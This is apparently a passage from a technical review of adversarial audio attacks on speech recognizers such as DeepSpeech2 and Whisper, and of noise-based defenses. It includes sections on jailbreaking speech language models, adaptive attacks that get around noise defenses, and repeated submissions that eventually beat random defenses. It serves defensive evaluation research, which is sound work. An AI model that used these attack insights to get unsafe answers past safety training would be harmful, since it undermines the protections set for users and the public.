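With σ = 0.02, the attacker needed a perturbation 9 to 13 times as large as on the undefended model. Its signal-to-noise ratio is 8 dB, which means it has 40% of the amplitude of the speech. Olivier and Raj estimate that perturbations become hard to hear at 20 to 25 dB, so a listener would almost certainly notice this one. The listener doesn't hear the defense's noise, because the defense adds it inside the system.

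In these experiments, the attack ended up about as loud as the defense's noise, at a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 10 to 17 dB for σ = 0.01 and 4 to 11 dB for σ = 0.02. This fits the earlier observation that noise begins to disrupt an attack when the two are about equally loud.

Retraining alone can provide much of the gain. At σ = 0.02, it made the attack 12 dB louder, and adding noise and voting at test time brought the total to 19 dB. Noise without retraining gave 17 dB, but raised the WER on ordinary speech to 72%. The two effects overlap, so there is no single correct way to divide the 19 dB between them. The 12 dB from retraining can't result from noisy gradients, since that model is not random.

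The full defense compares less favorably with MP3 compression. At σ = 0.01 it did only 2 dB better, with the same WER on ordinary speech, and needed 16 times as many passes. MP3's advantage may be smaller than it looks, because an attacker has to approximate the gradient through compression. Enhancement's advantage may also be smaller than it looks if the attack bypassed the filter when computing gradients. At σ = 0.02, enhancement added 3 dB but also raised WER on ordinary speech by 22 points.

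### Spoiling the transcript is still easy

An attacker who only wants to make the transcript wrong doesn't need a perturbation this loud. The next table gives the WER under untargeted PGD at four SNRs.

| Defense | σ | No attack | 35 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8% | 63% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| MP3 compression | – | 9% | 59% | 71% | 79% | 100% |
| Retraining only | 0.01 | 12% | 50% | 64% | 82% | 100% |
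| Noise, retraining and vote | 0.01 | 9% | 31% | 43% | 59% | 81% |
| Noise, retraining and vote | 0.02 | 14% | 34% | 46% | 60% | 77% |
| Noise, enhancement and vote | 0.01 | 20% | 34% | 46% | 60% | 70% |
| Noise, enhancement and vote | 0.02 | 36% | 40% | 46% | 56% | 71% |

The defense clearly helps. The undefended model had a WER of 63% at 35 dB, while the retrained and defended models reached about 60% only at 25 dB. The attacker therefore had to make the perturbation about 10 dB louder, or three times the amplitude, to do the same damage. But a transcript with a WER of 60% is still useless, and at 25 dB the perturbation is at the edge of what people notice. Even at 35 dB, the model with the best defense gets about three words in ten wrong.

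Olivier and Raj conclude that their strongest defense resists all attacks with inaudible noise. Their results support this for attacks that force the system to transcribe a chosen sentence, but not for untargeted attacks, unless "resists" means only that some of the words are still transcribed correctly.

Doubling the noise from σ = 0.01 to σ = 0.02 made the targeted attack 6 dB louder but hardly changed the untargeted results. With retraining, the WER was slightly higher at σ = 0.02 for the three quieter attacks and lower only at 20 dB. An operator who mainly worries about garbled transcripts would therefore gain little from the louder noise, which raises WER on ordinary speech by five points.

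### Voting cleans up the attacker's sentence too

Voting lowers the WER on ordinary speech but may not help against an attack. Olivier and Raj tested each defense with and without the vote. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for a single noisy pass and the second is for ROVER with 16 passes.

| Defense | σ | WER, no attack | WER, PGD at 30 dB | WER, PGD at 25 dB | Target WER, Carlini-Wagner | SNR, Carlini-Wagner |
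|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.01 | 34%, 29% | 66%, 64% | 84%, 81% | 13%, 7% | 15 dB, 15 dB |
| Noise only | 0.02 | 72%, 62% | 82%, 77% | 87%, 84% | 12%, 7% | 10 dB, 10 dB |
| Retraining | 0.01 | 11%, 9% | 46%, 43% | 57%, 59% | 11%, 8% | 14 dB, 14 dB |
| Retraining | 0.02 | 19%, 14% | 46%, 46% | 64%, 60% | 9%, 6% | 8 dB, 8 dB |
| Enhancement | 0.01 | 23%, 20% | 45%, 46% | 60%, 60% | 11%, 4% | 10 dB, 10 dB |
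| Enhancement | 0.02 | 41%, 36% | 55%, 46% | 62%, 56% | 13%, 6% | 5 dB, 5 dB |

On ordinary speech, the vote lowered the WER in every row, by 2 to 10 points. Under PGD, it usually changed the WER by less than 5 points. The largest improvement under PGD was 9 points, for enhancement at σ = 0.02, and in two cases the WER rose slightly. The vote did not change the SNR of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

The target WER also fell in all six rows, so the final transcript was closer to the attacker's sentence with the vote than without it. A perturbation that works against typical noise produces the attacker's sentence in most passes, with a few random mistakes. We should expect ROVER to correct those mistakes just as it would correct mistakes in the speaker's own words.

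### How much did the adaptive attack find?

Olivier and Raj also ran PGD without averaging against the defense that combined retraining with a vote. The comparison shows how much the defense gained from noisy gradients alone.

| PGD on the retrained defense | 35 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB | 15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradients | 29% | 39% | 54% | 66% | 90% |
| Average of 16 gradients | 34% | 46% | 60% | 70% | 92% |

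Averaging raised the WER by 2 to 7 points. Olivier and Raj treat this as proof that adaptive attacks are necessary, and as a sign that the robustness they report is real and not an effect of noisy gradients.

The figures are too rough to settle the second point. They appear under σ = 0.02 in the table but σ = 0.01 in the accompanying text. The adaptive WER for the same defense at 20 dB is 70% in these figures but 77% elsewhere in the paper, and that 7-point gap is as large as the biggest effect of averaging. A small difference between the two attacks is also ambiguous, because it could mean either that noisy gradients were never much of an obstacle or that 16 gradients per step were still too few to make a strong attack.

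Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, give a reason to favor the first explanation. They attacked five random image defenses that others had broken with EOT, this time without EOT but with more steps or smaller ones. The attacks still succeeded on 96% to 100% of images. Against one defense, 200 gradient computations did as well as the 30,000 in the original attack. The defense draws new noise at each step, so an attack that takes many small steps already averages over the noise. Olivier and Raj's PGD attack took 50 steps, so it used 50 different noise draws even without explicit averaging.

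### Would a stronger attack do better?

Fifty steps with 16 gradients each come to 800 gradient computations per recording. We can't tell from Olivier and Raj's results whether this was enough, because they didn't report how the WER changed with more. Tests of random defenses for images give conflicting answers:

- *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) found no significant gain from more than 10 gradients per step.
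- *DRIFT* (2025) found that accuracy kept falling as the number rose from 5 to 10 to 20. For the largest perturbations, the last doubling still removed more than 6 points.
- *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) studied noise inside the network. About 40% accuracy or more survived an attack optimized on a single noisy pass, but none survived an attack optimized on many.

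Sitawarin and colleagues found the largest difference between attacks. They tuned a random-transformation defense to be as robust as possible, then compared the standard EOT attack with one of their own. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 89% without an attack, 71% under standard EOT and 6% under the new attack, so testing with standard EOT alone would have made the defense look successful.

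The new attack used the gradients differently. It averaged the classifier's scores over the random passes before computing the loss, which made the gradients less noisy, and gave more weight to the parts of the gradient that varied least. It also added momentum, so each step partly followed the direction of the previous ones. None of these changes was enough alone. Accuracy fell to 23% with momentum only, and to 51% with only the other two changes. Accuracy kept falling for more than a thousand steps, although 10 steps are usually enough to test a model without randomness.

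These results may not carry over to speech. The image defense chose among dozens of transformations, including crops and color changes, while smoothing adds one simple kind of noise. The effect of that noise on the gradient is probably easier to average out. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the new attack was also only slightly better than the old one, reducing accuracy to 30% instead of 34%. Still, the Imagenette result shows that averaging gradients doesn't by itself make an evaluation reliable.

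Later experiments on speech used longer attacks. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) used 100 steps of PGD and 5,000 steps of Carlini-Wagner on seven undefended recognizers. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every recording at 40 dB against a Transformer with a CTC decoder, but on only 66% of recordings at 14 dB against a recurrent encoder-decoder.

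That is the same SNR as for DeepSpeech2 with noise at σ = 0.01, retraining and a vote, but this model had no defense. It isn't simply a more robust model, because PGD was more effective on recurrent models than on Transformers. Olivier and Raj suspect that the deeper encoder-decoder models have less useful gradients, and call the conflicting rankings hard to explain. A low SNR under one attack can therefore result from a poor search. The 8 dB for smoothed DeepSpeech2 shows how loud the perturbation had to be for one attack, and a better attack might succeed with a quieter one.

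### Does tolerance to noise undo the defense?

Gao and colleagues raise a more basic objection. With a random defense, the model has to be trained to tolerate the noise, or it becomes too inaccurate to use. But if the noise never changed the model's answer, it wouldn't affect an attack either. They prove, for the simple case of one-dimensional data with two classes, that the protection shrinks as the model becomes more tolerant of the noise. With a majority vote over many passes, the defended classifier becomes identical to the original one, and the protection disappears.

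Olivier and Raj's results don't show this trade-off. Retraining made DeepSpeech2 much more tolerant of noise, and the targeted attack then had to be 1 to 2 dB louder than with noise alone. At σ = 0.01, PGD at 25 dB raised the single-pass WER by 50 points without retraining and by 46 points with it.

The simple case may leave out what matters for speech. Its boundary between the classes is a single point, and voting over symmetric noise doesn't move it. A speech recognizer's boundaries are probably irregular, with thin regions where a small, precise change alters the transcript. Averaging over noise can remove these regions without changing the result for ordinary speech. Training on noise can remove them too, which would explain why retraining helped even without noise at test time.

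*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern for images. The adaptive attacks eventually defeated all three random defenses tested, but needed more steps and larger perturbations when the defense used more noise. Against one defense, doubling the noise raised the number of steps for a moderately confident result from 45 to 140. For highly confident results, the relative size of the perturbation needed was below 0.02 against defenses without randomness and above 0.035 against the stronger noise, a difference of about 5 dB.

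### What if the attacker simply tries again?

Fresh noise also gives a failed attack another chance. Suppose a perturbation produces the attacker's command in 5% of noisy passes, and the system uses one pass per recording. An evaluator would report that the defense stops 95% of attacks. But if the attacker can submit the same file N times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95ᴺ:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
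|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

The attacker can repeat attempts without the model's weights or any new computation. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the Nag Factor, a term from research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

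Whether repeated attempts are realistic depends on the system. An uploader can submit the same video again under another name, and a device near a smart speaker can play sounds all night. A bank that locks an account after three failed commands allows far fewer attempts.

How evaluators should count successful attacks also depends on whether the attacker can retry. *Stochastic Security* (2020) warns that judging a random classifier from only 10 to 30 passes can make a defense look too weak, because a chance error may count as a successful attack even when the classifier is right on average. That objection is fair if the attacker gets one attempt at a system that takes a vote over many passes. But an attacker who can keep trying can repeat the attack until a chance error occurs.

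A vote makes lucky successes much rarer. In the next table, the system acts on a command only if it appears in more than half of the noisy passes. For a given recording, the passes are independent, so the figures follow from the binomial distribution.

| Command appears in | Majority of 16 passes | Attempts for an even chance, 16 passes | Majority of 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of passes | 1 in 60 million | 43 million | practically never |
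| 30% of passes | 2.6% | 27 | less than 0.01% |
| 45% of passes | 26% | 3 | 13% |
| 55% of passes | 56% | 1 | 82% |

A majority vote over noisy copies of the audio protects well against perturbations that work only occasionally, and poorly against those that work about half the time. An attacker who can compute gradients will aim for the second kind. Adding more copies to the vote lowers the attacker's success rate when a perturbation works less than half the time, but raises it when the perturbation works more than half the time.

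### Using the same noise every time

The defender can instead fix the noise, so that the same file always gets the same transcript. Lucas and colleagues compared fixed noise with fresh noise on CIFAR-10. They ran an image classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture and grouped the results into votes of 1 to 100 copies. With fresh noise, accuracy fell as the simulated attacker made more attempts, even when each vote used 100 copies. Accuracy stayed the same with fixed noise because every attempt repeated the first result.

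They then ran PGD on both versions. Once a vote included about five copies, fixed noise was as robust as fresh noise. They conclude that the protection comes from combining several nearby inputs, not from the attacker's uncertainty about the noise. Another defense, which removes noise with a diffusion model, needed some variation in the noise. Its accuracy under attack was 67% with a single fixed noise pattern and 88% with fresh noise, but alternating among three patterns worked as well as fresh noise.

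Fixed noise has three drawbacks for speech. First, it stops only exact repeats. If an attacker shifts the file by a few samples or changes the perturbation slightly, the result may change, so the attacker effectively gets a new draw of the noise. A microphone never records exactly the same waveform twice, so fixed noise would probably do little to stop repeated attempts on a voice assistant.

If the noise is fixed, an attacker who knows it and has the model can test perturbations in private. If each attempt would have a 5% chance of working with fresh noise, then with fixed noise 5% of files work every time. The attacker can find one of those files before submitting anything.

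Third, the certificate no longer holds, because its statistical bound requires noise drawn independently of the recording. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can tailor the recording to it, and the passes then no longer give a fair estimate of how the recognizer behaves in random noise. Lucas and colleagues point this out, but were surprised by how little knowing the noise helped their simulated attacker in practice.

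Fresh noise is also more useful against attackers who don't have the weights and have to learn from the system's answers. It makes each answer partly random, so it is harder to tell whether a small change helped. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) tested this on images, with noise inside the network. Sending every query 5 or 10 times and averaging the answers weakened the defense, even when the total number of queries stayed the same, but the defense kept some of its advantage. The defender therefore has to choose between hindering attackers who search by querying and stopping those who repeat a finished attack.

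### Why the certificate misses most of the gain

Olivier and Raj's attacks needed a much louder sound to succeed against the defense. The randomized smoothing certificate accounts for almost none of this increase. For a ten-second recording and noise at 10 dB, it can certify a yes-or-no property of the transcript only against perturbations at 52 dB or quieter. The targeted attack on the retrained model at σ = 0.02 needed a perturbation at 8 dB, which is 44 dB louder, or about 160 times the amplitude.

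The gap is this wide because the certified radius has to hold for any recognizer that gives the same votes, including the least robust one. A recognizer that is far harder to attack gets the same radius if its votes are the same. Retraining the recognizer and adding no noise at test time made the attack 12 dB louder, but it provides no certificate.

No perturbation quieter than the certified SNR can change the certified property, and the attack shows that a perturbation at 8 dB can force a sentence. The quietest perturbation that would force a sentence on the same recording is somewhere between these two levels. Better attacks can only move the estimate from 8 dB toward the certified level, and these experiments don't show how far.

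An attack's loudness also matters only if someone is there to hear it or the attacker needs the recording to sound normal. In a living room, a perturbation at 8 dB would sound like obvious noise over the speech. On a video platform that filters hateful speech, an uploader may not mind some hiss as long as viewers can follow the words, and doesn't need to force a particular sentence. A perturbation at 25 dB, which few viewers would notice, gave the defended recognizer a WER of about 60%, which may be enough to get the recording past the filter.

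## Does noise protect Whisper and speech language models?

Most of the results so far come from DeepSpeech2, which loses a lot of accuracy in noise unless the defender retrains it. OpenAI trained Whisper on much more varied audio, with about 438,000 hours of English plus 243,000 hours in other languages for the multilingual models. A recognizer trained this way should lose less accuracy when a defender adds noise, but we can't infer from that how well the noise will stop attacks.

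### Adding noise to Whisper

Olivier and Raj compared Whisper's small model with a similarly sized Transformer from the SpeechBrain toolkit that was trained only on LibriSpeech. The table shows the WER of both.

| Recognizer | Clean audio | White noise as loud as the speech | PGD at 40 dB | PGD at 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain Transformer | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |

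Whisper performs far better in white noise but about the same under PGD attacks, so its varied training data gave it no extra protection against them.

They then added Gaussian noise to the input of Whisper's base model, without retraining it:

| Noise | No attack | PGD at 40 dB | PGD at 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| σ = 0.02 | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| σ = 0.03 | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

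Noise with σ = 0.02 prevented more than half of the errors under attack but nearly tripled the errors on ordinary speech. DeepSpeech2 needed retraining and a vote over 16 passes to get comparable results, so noise seems to help Whisper too, with less computation.

Raising σ to 0.03 made the WER worse in every column. The attack did less damage in the louder noise, adding 19 points instead of 26 at 35 dB, but the extra errors from the noise outweighed this. Louder noise might still help against louder attacks, which this test didn't include.

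Olivier and Raj expected larger Whisper models to do better with the defense, though they didn't test any. Without added noise, the largest model had a WER of 45.3% under the 35 dB attack, worse than the base model with the defense. But it is much more robust to white noise, so it would probably lose less accuracy if a defender added some.

The description of the experiment doesn't mention a vote, the number of noisy copies or averaging gradients over the noise. The figures are probably for a single noisy pass, so a vote over several might have lowered the WER on ordinary speech. An attack that averaged its gradients over the noise might have done somewhat more damage, as it did on DeepSpeech2. The attack was also untargeted, so the experiment doesn't show how loud a perturbation would have to be to make Whisper output a chosen sentence despite the noise.

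The guarantee of randomized smoothing covers PGD with an L2 limit, as Olivier and Raj write, but it does not cover perturbations this loud. With σ = 0.02 and 10,000 noisy copies, smoothing could certify a property of a ten-second recording's transcript only against perturbations at 46 to 53 dB or quieter.

### When the harm is an unsafe answer

Some newer systems, called speech language models, answer spoken requests without first transcribing them. An audio encoder passes the encoded sound to a large language model, which produces the reply. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, and an attack that gets an answer anyway is called a jailbreak.

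Noise can protect a speech language model more easily than a speech recognizer, because the defense works even if the model misunderstands a dangerous question and gives an irrelevant reply. A captioning service has to produce the correct transcript, so it still fails if the noise removes the attacker's sentence but leaves gibberish.

In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) tested noise flooding on four models they had built at Amazon, two from Flan-T5 and two from Mistral. They added white noise to each recording once and ran the model once. The test set had 360 recordings of people reading harmful questions, and they excluded those that a model had answered unsafely without an attack. They counted an attack as successful only if the language model Claude 2.1 judged the reply both unsafe and relevant to the question. The table shows the attack's success rate by the SNR of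 the added noise. All the models except the first were trained on transcription before they were trained to answer questions.

| Model | No noise | 60 dB | 48 dB | 30 dB | 24 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, no transcription practice | 90.3% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Flan-T5 | 90.9% | 8.1% | 4.4% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Mistral | 93.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Mistral with extra safety training | 93.9% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

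Noise at 60 dB, a thousandth of the speech's amplitude, blocked most of the attacks. The perturbations were just as quiet, averaging 62 to 68 dB, so this is another case where noise disrupts an attack of about its own size. The attack also stopped adjusting the perturbation as soon as it got an unsafe reply, which probably left little margin against noise.

The few remaining successes may have little to do with the attack. When Peri and colleagues added random noise to unattacked recordings and tried each one three times, their models gave at least one unsafe answer for 0.3% to 7.3% of the recordings. With SpeechGPT, a public model, the figure was 20.3% at 30 dB and 22.2% at 60 dB. A model with weak safety training may therefore give unsafe answers when the defender adds noise, even without an attack.

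To measure the cost, Peri and colleagues asked three of the models 100 harmless questions and counted the helpful answers:

| Model | No noise | 60 dB | 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 42 | 35 | 30 |
| Mistral | 79 | 70 | 71 |
| Mistral with extra safety training | 81 | 73 | 69 |

The reported loss was at most 15% for the more helpful models and 29% for Flan-T5. Surprisingly, the Mistral model lost nine answers with noise at 60 dB, which should barely affect its input, but only eight with much louder noise. With only 100 questions, part of the loss may be due to chance.

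### What an informed attacker can do

Peri and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack on the Flan-T5 model trained on transcription, using noise at 24 dB. The attack succeeded on 68.2% of the recordings, compared with 2.5% for the attack that ignored the noise. But its perturbations were far louder, averaging about a third of the amplitude of the speech (10 dB).

This result probably overstates the protection. The attack stopped after 100 steps, and Peri and colleagues acknowledge that a longer one could succeed more often. They don't mention averaging gradients over the noise. They also tested only a Flan-T5 model, and the Flan-T5 models took more steps to attack than the Mistral models.

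The 50 dB difference in loudness is uncertain too. The attack had no limit on loudness, and its steps were ten times as large as before. The larger steps alone could account for about 20 dB of the difference. Peri and colleagues found that the attack needed the larger steps to overcome the noise, but a method that searched for the quietest successful perturbation might find one well below 10 dB in loudness.

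Having to make the audio louder does little to prevent jailbreaks, because someone who wants a forbidden answer can submit the recording directly without anyone else hearing it.

### Louder noise and a quieter alternative

Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, measured the cost of louder noise on Qwen2-Audio, a speech language model whose audio encoder comes from Whisper. They compared it with a denoiser and with activation patching, a method that changes the model's internal activations and leaves the recording alone. It works as follows:

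1. Run the model on the recording and on a cleaner version of it.
2. Find the small share of neurons whose activations differ most between the two runs.
3. Run the model on the recording again, replacing the activations of those neurons with the ones from the cleaner version.

The table shows the WER on LibriSpeech's clean and more difficult test sets, and a score from 1 to 10 for the quality of answers in conversation. The noise levels are amplitudes on a scale from −1 to 1. The patching rows show one setting for the audio encoder, with 10% of neurons replaced, and one for the language model, with 5% replaced.

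| Defense | WER, clean | WER, difficult | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64% | 5.25% | 6.77 |
| White noise, 0.02 | 7.25% | 21.30% | 5.96 |
| White noise, 0.06 | 15.56% | 40.64% | 5.47 |
| White noise, 0.10 | 27.88% | 58.10% | 5.25 |
| Denoiser | 3.40% | 6.80% | 6.28 |
| Patching in the audio encoder | 2.86% | 6.27% | 6.41 |
| Patching in the language model | 3.15% | 5.89% | 6.80 |

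Even the weakest noise nearly tripled the errors on clean recordings and quadrupled them on difficult ones. This is consistent with the smaller loss that Peri and colleagues found, because their noise was probably quieter. The loudest noise in *SpeechGuard* was at an SNR of 24 dB, while an amplitude of 0.02 probably means about 4 to 16 dB on LibriSpeech, depending on whether it is the standard deviation or the maximum. Attacks on these models can be so quiet that a defender may not need noise as loud as 0.02, unless the attacker adapts.

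Patching reduced usefulness much less, but its protection is harder to judge. Djanibekov and colleagues took the replacement activations from a denoised copy when they measured usefulness, but from the original, unperturbed recording when they measured safety, which a real defender never has. The two sets of results therefore describe different systems.

The attacks were also computed against the undefended model. Qwen2-Audio gave a safe reply in 20.5% of cases without a defense and in 99.2% with the denoiser alone. These percentages come from matching phrases in the replies, so some meaningless replies may count as safe. Patching needs three runs of the model for every recording, plus the denoiser.

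### Changing the arithmetic

Precision-Varying Prediction, by Pizarro and colleagues, chooses at random among one 32-bit and two 16-bit number formats for each transcription. It doesn't change the audio, and relies on the fact that attacks tend to fail when the number format changes.

Carlini-Wagner perturbations made for 32-bit Whisper failed to produce the exact target sentence for 72 of 100 recordings in one 16-bit format and for 61 in the other. When the format was chosen at random, the exact sentence appeared in 56% of transcriptions. Across three versions of Whisper and two kinds of attack, this rate ranged from 49% to 77%.

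Choosing a format at random can't do much better than this. If a perturbation works in only one of three formats, the system picks that format a third of the time. An attacker who can submit the same file five times has an 87% chance of at least one success.

These results measure whether the attacker's sentence appears, so they don't show whether the user gets the right words. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on Whisper small for "PVP Vote", a term it doesn't define but that probably means a vote across formats. PVP Vote lowered the WER from 61.1% to 45.6% under PGD, but only from 77.7% to 76.1% under a gradient attack with momentum.

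An attacker who knows the defense also has only three formats to average over, which may explain why the adaptive attack on the German CTC models always succeeded. Pizarro and colleagues report no adaptive attack on Whisper.

They got more protection by using the formats for detection and combining them with DistriBlock's measurements of the recognizer's probabilities. The adaptive attack still reduced the strongest combination's AUROC to between 0.47 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. But it used perturbations that were louder relative to the speech. Their SNR, averaged over short frames, was between −0.5 and 3.6 dB, compared with 17 to 19 dB when the attack had to fool only the format comparison.

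### Adding noise to a model's internal codes

Shamsaie and Modarressi add the noise inside a speech-to-speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. Its encoder turns every 80 milliseconds of sound into a vector of 512 numbers. A quantizer then replaces the vector with codes from eight fixed lists, called codebooks. The language model receives only these codes, so an attack has no effect unless it changes them.

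In psychoacoustically aligned latent smoothing, Shamsaie and Modarressi add Gaussian noise during training to the vectors that enter the quantizer. The noise is strongest in the directions in which vectors with the same code vary most. They also add noise to the waveform, shaped to follow the masking threshold, and penalize the model when the noise changes its output.

The deployed version adds no noise and takes no votes, so it is a form of noise training. The certificate applies only to a separate version that uses the same weights but votes over 1,000 noisy copies.

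The table shows how often attacks succeeded against the deployed version and several alternatives. A hijack forces the model to give a reply the attacker chose, and a mute attack keeps it silent. The last column gives the WER when there is no attack and Whisper transcribes the model's spoken replies.

| Defense | Hijack | Mute | Jailbreak | WER, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 88.4% | 76.2% | 7.4% |
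| Denoiser (Demucs) | 53.7% | 49.2% | 44.6% | 7.9% |
| Training with Gaussian noise | 41.5% | 39.8% | 33.0% | 8.3% |
| Smoothing of the waveform | 28.9% | 26.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% |
| Training on PGD attacks | 19.4% | 17.2% | 15.8% | 8.9% |
| Latent smoothing, deployed version | 8.3% | 11.2% | 9.1% | 7.7% |

The attacker knew the weights and the defense, took 1,000 steps from each of five starting points, and had to keep the perturbation under the masking threshold. The deployed version isn't random, so noisy gradients can't explain the attack's low success rates against it. The quantizer blocks exact gradients, so the attack used the straight-through estimator, which can weaken an attack. But with the same estimator, the attack hijacked the undefended model 91.7% of the time.

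The shape of the noise seems to matter. When Shamsaie and Modarressi made the internal noise equally strong in all directions, the hijack rate rose from 8.3% to 13.6%. Without the noise in the waveform, it rose to 14.9%. They didn't test perturbations above the masking threshold, so the results don't show how loud a successful attack would have to be.

The waveform smoothing result is also one of the few recent tests of Olivier and Raj's approach on a newer model. Smoothing cut hijacks by about two thirds, but it had the highest WER in the table and made the model worse at taking turns in conversation.

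### Why the certificate needs the same noise everywhere

The proof for single labels assumes that the two clouds of noisy inputs it compares differ only in their centers. The training noise doesn't meet this condition because its covariance, the matrix that sets its strength in each direction, depends on the vector's code. An attacker who pushes a vector across the border between two codes therefore also changes the noise.

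This can fail badly, as a calculated example shows. Suppose the noise for one code has 20% more variance than average in half of the 512 directions and 20% less in the other half, and the neighboring code has the opposite pattern. A classifier could tell the patterns apart about 99.9% of the time by comparing how far a noisy copy lies from a point on the border in each half of the directions. It could then give label A to nearly every noisy copy on one side of the border and to almost none on the other, so a tiny perturbation could reverse a nearly unanimous vote.

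For the certificate, Shamsaie and Modarressi therefore keep the covariance Σ fixed. They rescale the vectors so that the noise is equally strong in all directions, apply the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, and then undo the rescaling. The vote can't change for any change δ to the vectors with

‖Σ^(−1/2) δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is again the lower bound on the leading label's probability. The condition describes an ellipsoid that is longest in the directions where the noise is strongest. The quantizer's rounding doesn't affect the proof, because the theorem holds for any function.

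Their definition allows either one Σ for all recordings or a Σ chosen for the recording being certified. A deployed system receives only the attacked recording, so if it chose Σ from that recording, its noise might differ from the noise in the certificate. Using one Σ for all recordings avoids this problem.

The certificate covers changes to the internal vectors. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues point out that noise added at different stages supports different claims, so the 47.0% of decisions certified at a radius of 0.5 can't be compared directly with the 31.5% that Shamsaie and Modarressi list for waveform smoothing unless both radii refer to the same space.

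### Tests on newer recognizers

Nobody seems to have published a 2026 test that adds Gaussian noise to the input waveform of a current recognizer and votes on the transcripts. Nafez and colleagues tested a related defense, diffusion purification, which adds noise to the recording and uses a generative model to remove it. They fine-tuned Whisper medium for Portuguese and attacked it with perturbations computed on another model. The WER under attack was 54.4% with purification, 62.5% with an ordinary denoiser, and 21.7% with their own fine-tuning method. On ordinary speech, the WER was 29.4% with purification and 15.1% with their method.

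*Never Stop Speaking* reports that the noise level at which an attack begins to weaken differs between speech language models, so a defender can't assume that a setting that worked for one model will work for another.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Where the randomness enters | Cost without an attack | Adaptive test | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on Whisper base, σ = 0.02 | Waveform | WER rises from 3.4% to 9.6% | No averaging described | None computed |
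| One noisy pass in a speech language model | Waveform | 7 to 12 fewer helpful answers per 100 | 68.2% success on one model | None |
| Activation patching | No randomness | WER rises from 2.64% to about 3%; three runs | None | None |
| Random number format | Arithmetic | Almost none | Every attack succeeded, on German CTC models | None |
| Latent smoothing, deployed | Waveform and internal vectors, in training only | WER rises from 7.4% to 7.7% | 8.3% hijacks | None |
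| Latent smoothing, certified | Internal vectors | 1,000 noisy copies | None reported | Small changes to the internal vectors |

The adaptive results can't be used to rank these designs because the attacks had different limits. The attack on the noisy Flan-T5 model had no loudness limit, while the attack on latent smoothing had to stay below the masking threshold. A fair comparison would run every defense on the same model and report the quietest perturbation that succeeds against each one.
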